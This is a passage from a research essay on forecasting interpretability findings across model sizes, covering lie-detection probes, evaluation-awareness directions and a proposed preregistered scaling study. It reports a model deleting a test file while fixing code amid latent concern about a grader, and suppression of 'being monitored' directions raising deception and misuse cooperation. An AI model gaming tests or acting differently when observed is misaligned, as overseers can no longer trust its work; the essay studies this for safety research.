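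|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Relative depth of the best layer | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy when asked directly | 35% | 59% |

Only the prediction for presence is correct, in the weak sense that the probe still beats chance at 32B. The prediction for depth is impossible because it is greater than 1, which marks the end of the network. The more sensible guess that the best layer stays near the end is also wrong. The prediction for the model's own answers is worse than chance.

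Three points are too few to forecast over a tenfold increase in size. The standard 95% prediction interval for the AUROC at 32B is 0.92 ± 0.86, which rules out almost no possible value. Adding the 7B and 14B models makes the line almost flat and moves the prediction to 0.75, very close to the measured value. But the interval still runs from about 0.50 (chance) to 0.99 (nearly perfect), so the close match is partly luck.

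### Lie detection in Llama 70B

The second case looks much more favourable. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector improved steadily from 1B to 3B to 8B. A straight line through its AUROCs would predict 1.006 at 70B, which is impossible, so it makes more sense to fit the remaining error, 1 − AUROC, with a power law:

1 − AUROC ≈ 0.019 N^−0.48

The curve passes within about 1.5% of all three points and predicts an error of 0.0025 at 70B, but the measured error was 0.005. Out of 10,000 pairs of one lie and one truthful answer, the detector misranked about 50, compared with the predicted 25.

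The forecast missed the AUROC by only 0.0025, which hardly matters for most purposes, but twice the expected error could matter a lot for a monitor that screens millions of answers. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on the use, which is another reason to state the error range first.

The close fit made the forecast seem more reliable than it was. The result fell outside its 95% interval of about 0.0015 to 0.0040. Rounding in the published scores, which have only three decimals, could raise the central prediction to at most about 0.0029. One possible cause of the miss is an error floor that the power law leaves out. If 0.3% of the answers in each class had the wrong label, even a perfect detector would have an error of 0.003. The slope may also partly reflect Meta's pruning of the 8B model to make the two smaller ones.

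A useful forecast should at least beat the assumption that nothing changes beyond the largest model already measured. One way to score this is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than assuming no change scores 0. The line through Manek's data scores −2.0 and the power law scores −0.3, so assuming no change would have been more accurate in both cases. These cases show that a forecast can fail even when the upward trend is plausible or the fit is very good. But two cases can't show that extrapolation generally fails, particularly as they were easy to pick after the fact.

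### Early traces as predictors

A small model's internals might give earlier warning of a capability than its behaviour does. The model could contain the parts of a mechanism and still fail the task that depends on it, and a researcher who found those parts would expect a larger model to succeed.

The best candidates for early signs of larger models' mechanisms are the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 4B and 8B. These features worked, but not reliably, and both models were too small to choose reliably between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen expect the short-range planning they saw in stories to become more reliable in the same way in larger models they have not examined, but they give no size or error range for this prediction.

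However, the traces of planning did not clearly come before the behaviour. Planning features became common at 4B, the same size at which the first correct uses of "an" appeared. Recording how often each model wrote "an" would also have predicted the ability, with far less work than training transcoders. Neither method would have given much warning to someone who stopped at 1.7B. The warning at 4B was also short, since 14B is only 3.5 times as large.

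An internal measurement is more useful when behaviour depends on which of two mechanisms is stronger. In Gao and Gao's test with swapped labels, extending lines through the Qwen3 figures for 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B predicts that at 8B the examples will have an influence of 3.4 nats and word meaning 2.9. The measured values were 3.9 and 2.85, so both predictions were fairly good. But the model's behaviour when the two conflict depends on the difference between them, which was predicted to be 0.5 nats and measured at 1.05. Small errors in forecasting two mechanisms can therefore produce a large error in forecasting behaviour.

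A fair test of early traces would compare them with the best forecast from outputs alone, including the probabilities that a model assigns to answers it doesn't give. Nobody appears to have made this comparison in advance. It matters because output probabilities are easy to record, and researchers can use them without first deciding which mechanism to look for.

### Why parameter count may be the wrong axis

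All of these extrapolations assume that size is the variable that matters. That is reasonable within one family, but frontier models differ from small open models in much more than size.

Even the parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3 30B has more total parameters than the ordinary 14B model, but it uses only about 3B per token, fewer than the 4B model. Total size might determine how many facts and features the model can store, and active size how much computation it can spend on each token. To put such a model on the same axis as ordinary ones, a forecaster has to choose one of the two counts, and the right choice may differ between mechanisms.

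Pretraining loss seems a better axis, because it summarises what a model has learned whatever its design. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to a similar one from OpenAI.

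Figures from that post show how much loss can miss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. The comparison between two OpenAI models is more striking:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
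| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a wide margin, but o3 beats it by 12 points. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers built such models by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points per year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models.

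These figures measure capability, and nobody has shown that mechanisms follow the same pattern. But reinforcement learning may encourage planning, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, and perhaps also evaluation awareness, because an automatic grader often scores the model. If so, a trend across small models with little of this training would underestimate both in frontier models, whatever its slope.

Better methods also change what a model of a given size can do. Kaplan writes that the recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency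 improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with about a thirty-sixth of the computation.

Results from a series of 2024 models of different sizes may therefore be of little use for predicting what is inside a 2026 model, even one of the same size. For example, Cooney and colleagues' lie-detection probe worked much better in Qwen3.5 4B than in the older Qwen3 32B. A capability index might be a better basis for forecasts than size, because it reflects the combined effect of pretraining, later training and better methods. But two models can reach the same score in different ways, and their mechanisms may depend on how they reached it.

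### Evidence from inside proprietary models

Developers can directly compare mechanisms across their own models, but they publish few of these comparisons. No developer appears to have traced one safety-relevant mechanism through several sizes of a current proprietary family and disclosed the sizes. The published comparisons are mostly between model generations, and they appear in research papers and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

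Lindsey's introspection study comes closest to comparing different sizes within one model family. It tested nine Claude models, including three from the same generation (Haiku 3, Sonnet 3 and Opus 3), which are generally assumed to be in ascending order of size. All nine models internally represented a word when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence, but reporting an injected concept was much less common.

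Lindsey also tested versions of the models that had the same pretrained base but were later trained not to refuse requests. Some of these did better than the ordinary versions, because certain older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises. Both versions in each pair are the same size, so a forecast based on size would have given them the same score. Later training alone can therefore change whether a mechanism appears to be present.

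Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports an intervention that the company had also made on earlier models. Anthropic computed directions for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It then suppressed each one across all layers, at roughly the highest strength that left the output intact. This increased cooperation with misuse and slightly increased deception. Suppressing random directions, such as one contrasting a train that arrives with a train that leaves, had smaller effects or no statistically detectable effect.

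Anthropic describes the overall result as in line with previous models, so a forecast that the effect would stay modest would have been right. This is some evidence that a mechanism's effect on behaviour can persist between generations. It is weak evidence about size, since Anthropic publishes neither model's parameter count, and the experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview. Even with these directions suppressed, that version misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention, so the change of generation affected behaviour more than the suppression did.

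The same system card shows how a tool can fail to find something in a frontier model. In one case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file while fixing a program. A tool that puts activations into words described concern about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. Sparse autoencoders showed no feature for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects that they were too small to learn one. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected what the model did. If a forecast had predicted such a feature, a researcher relying on these autoencoders would have wrongly counted the forecast as a failure.

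Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit Gemma 2 2B uses for two-step factual questions resembles one in Claude, a far more capable model. This is encouraging for research on small models, but researchers noticed the resemblance after studying both models rather than predicting it from Gemma, and nobody has counted the circuits that don't match.

Developers can usually learn more by examining a finished model than by forecasting what is inside it. Anthropic, for example, used several interpretability methods on Claude Opus 4.6 in its alignment assessment. Forecasts would mainly help developers before training, when there is no model to examine, and outsiders who never get access. The small "analog" models that Upadhyay and colleagues want developers to publish would help only outsiders, because they would come out after the frontier model. Distilling an analog from the frontier model might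 also make it more representative of that model but less useful for predicting what appears as models grow.

### A study that could settle the question

A proper test needs a family of models built for the purpose, with eight sizes doubling from 0.25B to 32B parameters. All would have the same ratio of depth to width as far as possible, be trained on the same data, and go through the same later training, with no distillation from larger models. Researchers would measure each mechanism in the five sizes up to 4B and then forecast it at 8B, 16B and 32B. Using three forecast sizes would show how quickly the error grows, which matters because a method that works for one doubling but fails at three is of little use for frontier models.

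Each size also needs several training runs. If a mechanism appears in half of all runs, the chance that it would appear in all of five runs or in none of them is only about 6%. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so five runs at each of the seven smaller sizes and three at 32B would cost about as much as eight runs at 32B. That is expensive for a university but modest for a frontier developer.

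Before anyone examines the larger models, the researchers would register:

- the mechanisms, including at least one that the smallest models lack;
- the prompts, the rule for choosing a layer, and the definition of an equal dose;
- a probability that each mechanism is present, and 80% intervals for its strength, location and behavioural effect;
- the rival forecasts to beat, including no change and the best forecast from outputs alone.

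A separate team would then take the measurements. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. Very wide intervals would pass that check too, so the forecasts must also be more accurate than rival forecasts. Registration is practical in this field, as Sadeghi and Becker fixed their rules before comparing probes with steering.

The design should also vary the training method while keeping model size fixed. Researchers could take one pretrained 32B model, train one copy only on example conversations, and train another with a large amount of reinforcement learning. If the forecasts hold for the first copy but fail for the second, size is not the main problem, and forecasting frontier models would require small models trained with the same reinforcement learning.

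A much cheaper study could use the next open model family that covers several sizes. A team could measure the small models on release day and publish its forecasts for the largest before examining that model's internals. With only one family and one training run per size, the team could not separate the effects of size from those of chance or training. The study would still provide a record of how often such forecasts come true, which the field lacks.
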